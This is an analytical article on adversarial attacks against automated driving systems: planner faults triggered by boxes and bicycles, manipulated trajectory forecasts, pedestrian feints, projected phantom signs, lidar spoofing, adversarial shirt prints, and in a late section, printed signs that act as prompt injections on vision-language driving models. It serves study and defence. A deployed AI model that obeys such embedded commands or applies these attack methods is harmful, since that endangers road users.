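In the first attack, cardboard boxes stopped a car running Autoware. After the car had waited half an hour, Wan and colleagues examined the code and confirmed that it would never have moved. In the second, parked bicycles beside an empty intersection kept a car running Apollo at a stop sign. In the third, Apollo counted a vehicle behind the car as occupying the neighbouring lane, which was empty, so the car didn't change lanes and missed its turn.

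They also marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and recorded lidar data while a person drove a real car along it. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and returned a decision to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that real sensor data can trigger the fault. But the software never controlled the car, so the experiment did not test whether the car would stop permanently on a real road.

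The results may not apply to commercial robotaxis, because they come from Apollo and Autoware, whose code was available, and robotaxi companies don't publish theirs. Wan told UCI, his university, that the software can "err on the side of being overly conservative", and that a car can become a traffic obstruction or worse as a result. The Waymo car stuck near the traffic cones suggests that commercial systems can have similar problems, though it may have got stuck for a different reason.

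### What a less cautious planner would give up

Only one of the nine faults is likely to be an ordinary programming mistake. Before driving around an obstruction, Apollo checks whether any single object blocks too much of its view. But it doesn't reset its measurements between objects, so it can treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one very wide object. Fixing this would not reduce safety, because the check would then work as its programmers intended.

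The other eight faults come from deliberate caution, and Wan and colleagues warn that reducing that caution could make the cars less safe. They discuss possible fixes but don't measure their downsides, though simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of them.

Apollo's buffer would have to shrink from 40 cm to just under 30 cm to let the car through the 2.7 m lane. That change matters little if the objects really are boxes, but a person stepping out from beside one at 1.4 metres per second would reach the car's path in 0.21 seconds instead of 0.29, and 0.21 seconds is barely enough time for the brakes to begin to act. Autoware's buffer would have to shrink from 1.2 m to less than 0.4 m, which would cut the time from 0.86 seconds to under 0.29. At 40 km/h, a car travels more than 6 metres in the time lost.

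Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed, because a slower car needs less room to stop. This seems the most promising of their ideas. With the braking figures used earlier, a car can stop in about 1.1 metres at 10 km/h, compared with 11 metres at 40 km/h. At 10 km/h, it could pass between the boxes with a smaller buffer and lose only a few seconds. An attacker could still slow the car but could no longer keep it stopped. Choosing the right buffer for every speed, vehicle and road is difficult, and Wan and colleagues leave that to future work.

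They also suggest training the system to detect suspicious arrangements, such as objects placed on both sides of a narrow lane. This is riskier, because rubbish bins on collection day can form the same pattern. If the car drove less cautiously whenever the system detected a possible attack, it might do so on a street where a child is standing behind a bin.

The faults at intersections need different fixes. If Apollo ignored bicycles that don't move, it would no longer wait for parked ones, but it might also set off in front of a cyclist who has stopped with one foot on the ground. Checking for a rider would be safer if the detector is reliable. At crosswalks, a smaller distance limit would make the car drive past people who are about to step out. Waiting for a limited time and then starting slowly would be less risky, because the car would still stop for everyone at first.

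Some of Apollo's caution is worth keeping. It treats an unidentified moving object as a pedestrian, which can cause needless stops. Uber's software in Tempe treated unidentified objects as stationary, which is nearly the opposite approach.

### Later tests of Apollo

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested for a milder form of the same problem. The tests started with scenes in which Apollo took the best path, then added traffic cones or vehicles that should not have changed it. A scene counted as an error if Apollo reached its destination by a clearly different path. The program found an average of 63.9 such scenes, against 35.4 for the best of nine other methods. Like PlanFuzz, it gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings. The study shows that harmless objects can cause detours, but it adds no evidence about permanent stops because it excluded trips that Apollo failed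 to complete.

Ordinary roadside objects can cause more kinds of error when a test runs the perception software as well as the planner. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside simulated roads, following official and industry guidelines. Bins, for instance, had to be at least half a metre apart and could not block the road or footpath. These arrangements led Apollo 7.0 to break 15 of the 24 traffic laws in the test. In most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed, but in one case bins overloaded the perception system and the software mistook a red light for green. The study attributes the violations to misperception, so they differ from the planner faults that PlanFuzz found.

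Most research on planners still looks for hazardous driving rather than excessive caution. *SafePlanner* (2026), for example, uses the internal structure of Apollo's planner to guide its tests for hazardous driving.

### Do learned planners have the same weakness?

When Wan and colleagues published their study, they considered learned planners too experimental for real roads. Since then, researchers have developed many end-to-end planners, in which a trained network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Such a network has no line of code that adds 0.4 m to a box, so the Apollo fault can't occur in the same form. The network could still learn to be too cautious, for example if the drivers in its training data rarely passed between objects in a narrow lane.

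The closest evidence comes from *SimADFuzz* (2024), which tested InterFuser, a driving system built around a trained network, and found 35 distinct violations. The car got stuck in 11 of them. In one, it failed to change lanes when a pedestrian stood still in front of it for too long. In another, it misjudged a traffic light and stayed on a ramp.

These cases show that a system with a learned driver can get stuck, but they don't repeat the PlanFuzz result. The pedestrian was in front of the car, so stopping was correct and the error was failing to go around. InterFuser is also only partly learned. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) groups it with systems that use handwritten rules to check or limit what the network proposes. In the tests, its settings capped the speed at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and some of its caution may have come from the rules.

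Other studies suggest that learned planners may brake too little, and a planner that does might drive past the boxes without stopping. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a bias towards keeping the current speed because most training data shows cars driving straight ahead. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners on dangerous scenes in which a collision was avoidable. When a vehicle ahead braked, one planner had an at-fault collision in 58% of cases and the other in 15%.

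*Old-School Planners* notes that learned planners tend to copy the previous action of the driver they imitate. A planner that has stopped for any reason could therefore stay stopped simply because it is not moving. Learned planners can also be misled by false evidence. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used images displayed on another vehicle to lead simulated cars off their routes in 34 of 39 trials, but this is weak evidence of how the cars would respond to harmless objects.

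These results don't show whether learned planners share the weakness. A direct test could use the planning invariants, because they depend only on where the objects are and what the car does. Researchers would have to replace PlanFuzz's distance measure, which relies on comparisons written in code. Wan and colleagues suggest instead using gradients, which measure how a network's output changes with small changes in its input. Researchers could run the network first on its own and then with its handwritten safety rules, to tell whether the network or the rules stopped the car.

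## Small changes in movement that mislead a predictor

The boxes and bicycles in the PlanFuzz tests stayed still, so the planner needed only their positions. For moving objects, it also needs a trajectory prediction, and road users can influence that prediction by how they move.

Researchers have studied these small changes in movement mostly with cars, where the attacker drives a carefully calculated path near the automated car. There is less evidence about pedestrians, who also have a much simpler method.

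### How a recent path becomes a forecast

A trajectory predictor uses a road user's recent positions to predict the next ones. Researchers using Apolloscape, a dataset of recorded city traffic, typically give a model six positions, half a second apart, and have it predict the next six. The model updates its forecast each time it receives a new position.

The simplest forecast assumes that the road user keeps the same speed and direction. Suppose a car is driving straight, but its latest position is 0.2 m further left than it would otherwise have been. It has apparently moved 0.2 m sideways in half a second, or 0.4 metres per second. The forecast for three seconds later is therefore too far left by

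0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4 m

The error in the forecast is seven times as large as the change in the path.

Neural networks use more of the path than this, and some also use maps and the movements of nearby vehicles. But their predictions still have to take small sideways movements into account, because real lane changes begin that way.

### Searching for a misleading path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the small changes that mislead such networks most. Their program starts with a normal path for the attacker's car and adds a small random change. It then repeats three steps up to 100 times:

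1. Shrink the change if it breaks a limit on how the car may move.
2. Run the predictor on the changed path and measure how far the forecast has moved in the direction the attacker wants.
3. Use the model's gradients to adjust each position so that the forecast moves further.

To fake a lane change to the left, the program maximises the average of

(predicted position − actual position) · L

over all the forecast positions, where L is an arrow of length 1 pointing left. By default, no position may move more than 1 m from the normal path. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

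Computing gradients requires full access to the model. An attacker who can only run the model can instead try ten candidate changes at once and move them towards the best ones found so far. This worked about as well as using gradients.

Across three models and three datasets, the attacks that used gradients increased the average forecast error by 167%. In 62% of cases, the forecast moved by an average of more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane. These attacks had to mislead only one forecast, but a moving car keeps making new ones, and the attacker can drive only one path. On Apolloscape, 54% of shifts exceeded 1.85 m for single forecasts, compared with 22% when the same path had to mislead every forecast for three seconds.

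### A lane change that never happened

In the study's main example, another car drives alongside the automated car and stays in its own lane. When the other car followed its normal path, the forecasts had an average sideways error of 0.18 m. Zhang and colleagues then allowed each position on that path to move by up to 0.5 m and searched for a three-second path that would make the other car seem to move left. The average error rose to 1.27 m. In the first three forecasts, the other car's predicted path crossed the automated car's path, as it would in a lane change.

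Following planning rules like those in Baidu's Apollo, the automated car would try to stop before the point where the paths crossed. The calculated deceleration was 12 metres per second squared, which a real car probably couldn't reach, since police in Tempe measured about 9 for Uber's SUV. The car would brake as hard as it could, and a driver close behind might hit it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, where it also wrongly predicted a lane change and braked, but they don't report how hard.

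As a defence, they retrained the predictor with random disturbances added to half of its training paths. They also smoothed every path by averaging each position with its two neighbours. In the lane-change example, this reduced the average error to 0.91 m and the required braking to 6 metres per second squared. The error was still five times its normal size, and the braking was twice as hard as the gentle braking in earlier examples.

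Smoothing helps only in part because it reduces a zigzag but leaves a steady drift unchanged. If a car's last three sideways positions are 0, 0.3 and 0 m, smoothing reduces the middle one to 0.1 m. If they are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m, the middle one stays at 0.1 m. In another of the study's examples, the attacker hid a real lane change, and the automated car recognised it 2.5 seconds late. Smoothing did not help there because the misleading path was already smooth.

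Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by looking for unusually variable acceleration. Their detector caught 88% of the misleading vehicle paths but wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones.

### Could a real car follow the path?

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue that many of these paths are unrealistic. Positions half a second apart give only a rough estimate of how sharply a car is turning, so a path can meet the limits even though no car could drive it. When they repeated the search by Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes, another dataset of city traffic, 9% to 14% of the paths turned too sharply. With corrected limits, the attack had almost no effect. For one model, the average forecast error was 1.83 m without an attack, 2.34 m with the original search and 1.88 m with the corrected one.

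This doesn't disprove the lane-change example, which used a different dataset and model. But the limits for that dataset allowed acceleration of up to 9.9 metres per second squared, roughly the maximum that Cao and colleagues give for a top sports car.

*AdvDO* avoids the problem by searching for changes in acceleration and steering instead of changes in position. A simple model of a car then works out the path in small time steps Δt:

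new speed = speed + acceleration × Δt

new heading = heading + speed × curvature × Δt

With this method, the average error for the same model rose to 3.39 m, so realistic paths can still mislead a predictor. However, the attacker needs to know the model's parameters and the past and future paths of everyone nearby.

Cao and colleagues also connected a predictor to two planners and ran 150 simulated scenes. When the car followed a six-second plan without changing it, the attacks led to 26 collisions with one planner and 10 with the other. When it replanned every half second, as a real car would, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. With one of the planners, the car also left the road in 23 scenes despite replanning. These are the most serious simulated results in this research, but they probably overstate the danger, because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not brake or swerve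 for a car that stopped in front of them. The results also don't show how many collisions would have happened without an attack.

### An attack that needs only yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much less and learns only whether each path they try succeeds. An attack succeeds if it shifts the forecast by an average of more than 2 m sideways, or 3 m forwards or backwards. The path must also stay within physical limits taken from *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024).

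The search starts with a large change that misleads the predictor and gradually shrinks it, keeping only versions that still succeed. In one example, the change fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 tries and to 0.29 m after 2,007. In the main tests, which allowed 1,000 tries per scene, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against models without a map and 41% against a model with one. A map probably helps because it gives the model information that the attacker cannot change by driving differently.

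Even a yes-or-no answer would be hard for an attacker to get on a street. It requires comparing the predictor's forecast with the path the car actually took, and a robotaxi doesn't show its forecasts to other drivers. An attacker could watch whether the robotaxi brakes, but could hardly repeat the same encounter 1,000 times.

It is more realistic for an attacker to practise on a different model from the one they are targeting. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the paths they designed for one model also increased the error of another, but the resulting errors averaged between 16% and 65% of those in the original model.

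| Study | What the attacker must know | What counts as success | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's parameters, or its output for any path | A larger forecast error | Calculated braking of 12 m/s²; braking in a simulator |
| Cao and colleagues (*AdvDO*) | The model's parameters and everyone's past and future paths | A larger forecast error | Collisions and road departures in simulation |
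| Li and colleagues (*DTP-Attack*) | Whether each attempt succeeded | An average shift above 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthways | Not tested |

None of these studies had anyone drive a misleading path near a real automated car. Li and colleagues write that a false turn would trigger emergency braking, but they infer this from the size of the forecast error.

### Training a predictor to resist

Adversarial training adds misleading paths to a model's training data, together with the correct forecasts. In *AdvDO*, it reduced the share of forecasts that were badly wrong under attack from 44% to 36%, but without an attack, that share rose from 28% to 35%. The attack had little effect on the retrained model partly because the model was already worse in ordinary traffic. Since nearly all traffic is ordinary, the retraining could easily make a car less safe overall.

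In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) report a much better trade-off. Combining adversarial training with extra training examples designed for traffic improved performance under attack by 46% and worsened it on normal data by only 3%. The resulting model also led to fewer severe accidents when they connected it to a planner.

### What carries over to pedestrians

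Pedestrian predictors also turn small changes in movement into large changes in the forecast. They often take a pedestrian's last eight positions, recorded 0.4 s apart, and forecast the next 4.8 s. If a forecast simply continued the latest movement, a shift of 0.1 m in the last recorded position would change the estimated speed by 0.25 m/s and the final predicted position by 1.3 m. This could move the predicted position from the pavement into the road.

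Pedestrians can also change speed and direction much faster than cars, so physical limits rule out fewer paths. But a pedestrian would find it hard to follow a calculated path to within a few centimetres, especially without knowing when the car records their position.

*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021) describes an attack that tests whether pedestrian predictors have learned that people avoid one another. The attack slightly changes one person's recorded positions until the model forecasts that this person will collide with someone else. Zhang and colleagues note that the study doesn't cover the effect on real systems, such as a car's braking.

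An attacker could also try to make a pedestrian who is about to cross seem likely to stay on the pavement. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this danger. Few people would try it with their own movements, since the car might hit them, so making the car brake unnecessarily is a more plausible goal.

### A guarantee for pedestrian forecasts

*TrajRS* offers a certified defence, meaning a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It runs a predictor on many copies of a pedestrian's path, each with random noise added. It then counts how many copies lead to forecasts within a chosen safety distance of the path the person really took. From that count, it calculates a radius:

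R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with safe forecasts. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. For any change smaller than R, at least half of the noisy copies would still give safe forecasts.

Suppose σ is 0.3 m and all 1,000 noisy copies are safe. At the confidence level used in the study, p is about 0.993, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.46, and R is about 0.74 m. For one example pedestrian, *TrajRS* reports a radius of 0.73 m for two of four predictors, which is close to the maximum for these settings. The other two had no guarantee at a safety distance of 2 m, but at 3 m their radii were 0.25 m and 0.17 m.

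The radius limits the combined change across all positions. If all eight positions move by the same amount, 0.73 m allows only about 0.26 m each (0.73 / √8). A forecast also counts as safe if its average error is at most 2 m, which is far too much at a kerb. Because the calculation needs the path the person later took, it can test a predictor in advance but can't certify a forecast while the car is driving.

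The effect of added noise on accuracy depends on the predictor. One model's average error barely changed, going from 0.29 m without noise to between 0.26 and 0.28 m with it. Another's rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m at the highest noise level. These figures count only the best of 20 forecasts for each person, and a planner can't know in advance which forecast is best.

### Changing the skeleton

Other attacks target models that classify what a person is doing from how their joints move. In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) shifted selected joints slightly while keeping each bone within 10% of its original length. On one set of 3D recordings, this misled six of eight models at least 99% of the time and the other two 88% to 89%. When people saw the altered skeletons, 92.5% still chose the original action.

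The attacker falsifies the joint data after a camera has recorded the person, for instance while the data is being sent to a remote server, so nobody has to move differently. If a car estimates poses on board, an attacker would have to break into its software to do the same. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that earlier attacks leave unnatural jitter, and use a generative model to produce smoother movements. But they still alter data, and their method doesn't establish that a person could perform those movements in front of a camera.

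One experiment in *Bones of Contention* comes closer to a real change in posture. The researchers took recordings of actions done mostly with the upper body and replaced the lower body with one that was sitting, crouching or kneeling. This doesn't change the action, since a person can drink water while kneeling, but it misled the six models tested in 5% to 37% of cases. The attack required no access to the model. The researchers only combined recordings, but people could adopt these postures themselves.

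This weakness could matter for a gesture classifier if the position of an officer's legs affected how it classified a raised palm. It applies less directly to crossing prediction, where the legs are among the most useful evidence. Fang and López's pose model did not use the arms, so waving could not have changed its result unless the rest of the body moved too.

The defences were weak. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the small joint changes from 98% to 90%. Randomised smoothing, the technique behind *TrajRS*, stopped at most 7% of the attacks, partly because its guarantee and the attacks use different measures of the size of a change.

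No published attack seems to target crossing predictors specifically, although one may exist under another name. The results for trajectories and skeletons suggest that such an attack would work on recorded data. They are much weaker evidence that a pedestrian could carry it out on a street.

### A person who feints a step

A pedestrian can make a car brake without any of this, by walking briskly towards the road and stopping at the edge.

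Suppose a person walks at 1.4 metres per second and can slow down at 2 metres per second squared. They need about half a metre to stop, so they can still decide to stop until about 0.35 seconds before they would enter the car's path. To stop gently, a car approaching the same point at 40 km/h has to start braking about 1.9 seconds before it would arrive. If the two would arrive together, the car's last chance to brake gently comes about a second and a half before the person's last chance to stop. During that time, someone who will stop can move exactly like someone who will cross, so even a perfect predictor could not tell them apart.

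*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) points out that if an altered path amounts to a different manoeuvre, the forecast may correctly describe what the road user is now doing, in which case the attack has not deceived the car. For example, a person who walks towards the road is approaching it, and the forecast becomes wrong only when they stop. An attentive human driver would probably have braked too.

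Calculating an optimal movement adds little to a feint, because the yielding threshold is low and the attacker doesn't need to shift the forecast by much. A feint also requires no copy of the model and should work on many different systems, because it depends on how quickly people and cars can stop.

Optimisation could matter if it found a movement that made the car brake but would not worry a human driver, such as a slight shift of weight well back from the kerb. The car would then have misread the person. Such a movement would also be harder to recognise as deliberate, and harder to punish. Developers could use the same search to find these movements first, and check whether ordinary people make them by accident. Shifting feet misled Wang and Papanikolopoulos's pose model in this way.

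The car's best protection against a plain feint is to brake early and gently, then speed up again once the person has stopped. If a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second and then accelerates at 1.5, it loses about 0.4 seconds. If it brakes to a complete stop and accelerates back to 40 km/h at the same rates, it loses about 5.6 seconds, plus any time spent standing still. A single feint is therefore almost harmless if the car revises its prediction quickly, but someone who keeps feinting, like the cyclists in Golden Gate Park, can still hold the car up.

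## Projected figures and printed clothing that make a car brake

A projected picture, a laser or a printed pattern gives the car false evidence, unlike a feinted step, which the car measures accurately. Researchers have fooled detectors this way many times but have found it much harder to change what a whole car does.

### Projected people and split-second stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether driver-assistance systems can tell an object from a picture of one. They used the Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's hardware, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera system that warns drivers about hazards and reads road signs. Both require a human driver to watch the road.

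On a closed road, researchers projected a picture of a person onto the surface in front of a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car treated the picture as a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph. This demonstration shows that a commercial car can brake for a projected image, but it doesn't provide a success rate over repeated runs.

The researchers also measured how briefly a stop sign could appear and still be recognised. They projected one onto a screen two metres in front of the Tesla for between one and 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising an article in Wired, gives a limit of 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye system.

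In a further test, they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played it on a television that stood in for a digital billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. (On their project page, Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds for this test, which may be a confusion with the Mobileye limit.)

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no solid object for them to detect where the picture was. Nassi and colleagues think the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of relying on the camera when the other sensors find nothing. They had no access to Tesla's reasons, but such a policy would follow from the low threshold for yielding worked out earlier.

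The researchers sent their findings to Mobileye and Tesla in 2019. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports the companies' replies as the researchers relayed them. Mobileye said there was no flaw, because its system had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers answered that this change had not affected the braking for the projected person.

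Tesla's objection therefore applies to stop signs but not to the pedestrian. Mobileye's answer is reasonable for a device that advises a driver, who can see that the sign is part of an advertisement, but it would not be good enough for a robotaxi.

### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues proposed a second check, GhostBusters, that examines each sign after the ordinary detector has found it. Four small neural networks look at different properties:

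- whether the sign is in a plausible place;
- whether its surface looks like a sign instead of, say, bricks or leaves;
- whether its brightness is normal;
- whether the scene shifts between frames as it would around a solid object.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. At a setting that rejected no real signs in the test, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so speed would not be an obstacle.

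GhostBusters rejected no real signs in the test, but this is only limited reassurance because the researchers chose its setting to produce that result. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.06%, or one real sign in 1,700. The researchers collected the images with a dashboard camera, photographing real signs at night and projected ones on nine surfaces. They did not train or test GhostBusters on pedestrians, though the projected pedestrian was the more worrying result.

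### Tests on other commercial cars

Later researchers produced similar errors without a projector. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements with elements that the Mobileye 630 PRO detected as road signs. It also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light, so such errors can happen without an attacker.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the opposite effect on four commercial car models, putting printed patterns on real stop signs and speed limit signs to keep the cars from recognising them. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of about 52% in the original studies, which had mostly used research models. However, one attack worked every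 time against one function of one car.

Wang and colleagues found a probable reason. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it and its location in memory until they pass it. An attack therefore has to succeed only once to make a false sign appear, but to hide a real sign it has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it.

An attack that creates a false sign has to fool the car only once, whereas one that hides a real sign has to work every time the car could detect it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time will keep it hidden for all ten in about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time will succeed at least once in about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the principle. Remembering earlier detections can protect a car against hidden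 signs but make it more vulnerable to a stop sign that appears for a fraction of a second.

### A false obstacle in lidar data

Lidar measures distance, so a flat picture can't register as a solid body. But an attacker can use a laser to send the sensor false echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studied whether this could make Baidu's Apollo report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead.

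The researchers first reproduced an earlier laser attack and tried various false shapes, including a wall, but Apollo's detector reported no obstacle in any of these trials. They then used a program to search for arrangements of false points that the detector would report as an obstacle. With 60 points, the most they could place reliably, the search succeeded about 75% of the time. A real vehicle can produce about a thousand points, but the false obstacles needed far fewer because Apollo grouped the false points with genuine reflections from the ground. In one case, Apollo grouped 20 false points into an obstacle of 283 points.

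In Apollo's simulator, the altered data made a car travelling at 43 km/h stop within one second. In a second scene, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green.

The simulator had no physics engine, so the car carried out the planner's one-second stop exactly. A real car would have taken longer, because losing 43 km/h in a second requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, the same unrealistic rate as in the false lane change described earlier.

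Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the details of Apollo's software, and they did not aim a laser at a moving car. Apollo classified every false obstacle in the successful attacks as a vehicle, so the study doesn't show that lasers can create a false pedestrian.

Later work has made some of these assumptions easier to meet. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes a stronger method for newer lidars. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors instead of lasers to make objects appear in lidar data or disappear from it, and disrupted the Autoware driving system. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of such attacks, a false lidar object makes a car brake only if the car's software gives lidar more weight than the other sensors and the object appears close to the car and persists for some time.

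### Two pedestrians who look like a stop sign

Clothing is a simpler way to give a driving system false evidence. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) designed a shirt print that looks to people like a red camellia but contains a pattern that a detector tends to classify as a stop sign. They developed it on YOLOv5, a widely used detector, which reported a stop sign in about 33% of test images with the pattern and under 1% with the plain flower.

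They then tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They needed a driving program that stops properly at stop signs, and of the 27 they tried, only SimLingo did. SimLingo uses a language model to interpret camera images, and the researchers used its text output to count how often it reported stop signs and pedestrians. They removed the stop sign from a junction, put pedestrians on the pavement and ran each version ten times. They counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign.

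| Print on the shirts | One person, standing or walking | Two people, standing | Two people, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When two people took part, each wore half the image, and the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. The car never stopped for one person or for people standing still. It stopped in five of ten runs when two people with the hidden pattern walked along with it.

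The model also made errors in the unsuccessful runs. It falsely detected a stop sign an average of 18 times per run when one person stood there wearing the pattern, and 10 times when the person wore an ordinary shirt. It did so six times per run even when nobody was there, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues interpret as general caution near junctions. The model may also have learned that junctions like this one usually have a stop sign.

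### Why size and persistence mattered

The researchers showed that the size of the print matters. The car stopped when they put the pattern on a signpost in place of a real stop sign. It also stopped for one pedestrian when they enlarged that person until the print was as big as a sign, but not when the person was normal size.

An object's apparent size depends on its width divided by its distance. A 35 cm shirt print at 21 metres looks as wide as a 75 cm stop sign at 45 metres. A car at 40 km/h needs 21 metres to stop gently, so the print is still small in the image when the car would have to start braking. Two people side by side roughly double the width.

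The pattern stays in view for longer if the person walks in the same direction as the car. A car at 20 km/h covers the last 15 metres to a standing person in 2.7 seconds, but takes 3.6 seconds to reach someone walking ahead of it at 1.4 metres per second. If the car has already slowed to 8 km/h, it takes about 7 seconds to reach the standing person and 18 to reach the walking one. Each false report that slows the car therefore leaves more time for another to slow it further.

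Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues explain this in much the same way, saying that repeated reports slowed the car before it reached the junction and made a full stop more likely. But the number of reports can't be the whole cause, because SimLingo reported a stop sign about 26 times per run when the two people stood still and about 22 times when they walked. The timing of the reports, and whether pedestrians were reported in between, may have mattered more. Pedestrian reports averaged 8.3 when the pair stood still and 1.6 when they walked.

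The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the walking. Two people walking towards a junction give a car reason to slow down whatever they are wearing, and the car stopped once for a pair in ordinary shirts. The attack therefore combined false evidence of a stop sign with misleading movement. An attentive human driver might have slowed for the pair, but would not have mistaken them for a stop sign.

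Ten runs per condition are too few to measure how much the hidden pattern contributes. The difference between five stops with the pattern and none with people standing still is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). The differences between those five stops and the one for walkers in ordinary shirts (p ≈ 0.14) or the three for the plain flower (p ≈ 0.65) could well be due to chance. Even the complete failure with one person is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%.

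All the results come from one driving program at one simulated junction. The simulation set the pedestrians' speed from the car's exact speed, which people on a street could only estimate by eye. Nobody has shown that the shirts would stop a real car, and a robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map would have more evidence that a stop sign on a shirt isn't a real one.

The finding about persistence may not apply to every car either. The commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested store a sign in memory after detecting it once, so a brief false sign might be enough. Researchers need to know how the rest of the system handles a detector's error before they can predict whether it will make the car brake.

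### Written signs that act as commands

A driving system built on a vision-language model can detect a written sign correctly but mistake its words for a command. Ordinary software receives commands and camera images separately, but a vision-language model processes them together and may not distinguish between them.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on DriveLM, a method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about a street scene before choosing an action. They added signs to street images and counted how often the model chose the action written on the sign. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in about 82% of cases, including on images that had not been used to design the signs. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in a little over half, but it also chose the same action in about 30% of cases without any sign.

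The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had an obstacle in front of it. The correct response was to stop, but GPT-4o's response was to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it was off to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. These percentages measure the model's responses to photographs, not collisions.

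The model's written reasoning is the most worrying part. GPT-4o noticed the obstacle, wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, and then took the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. In a street scene, it chose to turn although pedestrians were crossing. GPT-4o had seen the danger, so a better detector would not have prevented the error.

The signs came from a search over wording and appearance, and simple handwritten-style commands often failed. GPT-4o is also a general model from 2024, not trained specifically for driving. The results show a weakness in the method, but they don't show that any robotaxi on the road has it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to a small ground vehicle driven by six different models, indoors and outdoors.

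These attacks are more dangerous than most described earlier, because a false command to proceed can send the car towards a person it has correctly detected.

### Comparing sensors

A picture of a person projected onto the road has no height, so lidar or radar could expose it. But the simplest rule, braking for a person only when the camera and lidar both detect one, would make the car ignore real people whom either sensor missed.

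If a car's camera detects a person in the lane but its lidar doesn't, the car should still brake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of 10,000 camera detections of a person in the lane, 9,900 are of real people and 100 are of pictures. If lidar misses 1% of real people and never mistakes a picture for a person, it will find nothing in 99 of the real cases and all 100 of the false ones. So when the sensors disagree, there is about a 50% chance that a real person is in the lane, which is 500 times the yielding threshold of 0.1%.

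More lidar scans would help only if the misses were independent, and someone in dark clothing that reflects little laser light might be missing from every scan. Giving lidar a veto would also give attackers a new target, since the mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving* can remove real objects from its data. Cao and colleagues note that comparing sensors works only if most of them are working correctly.

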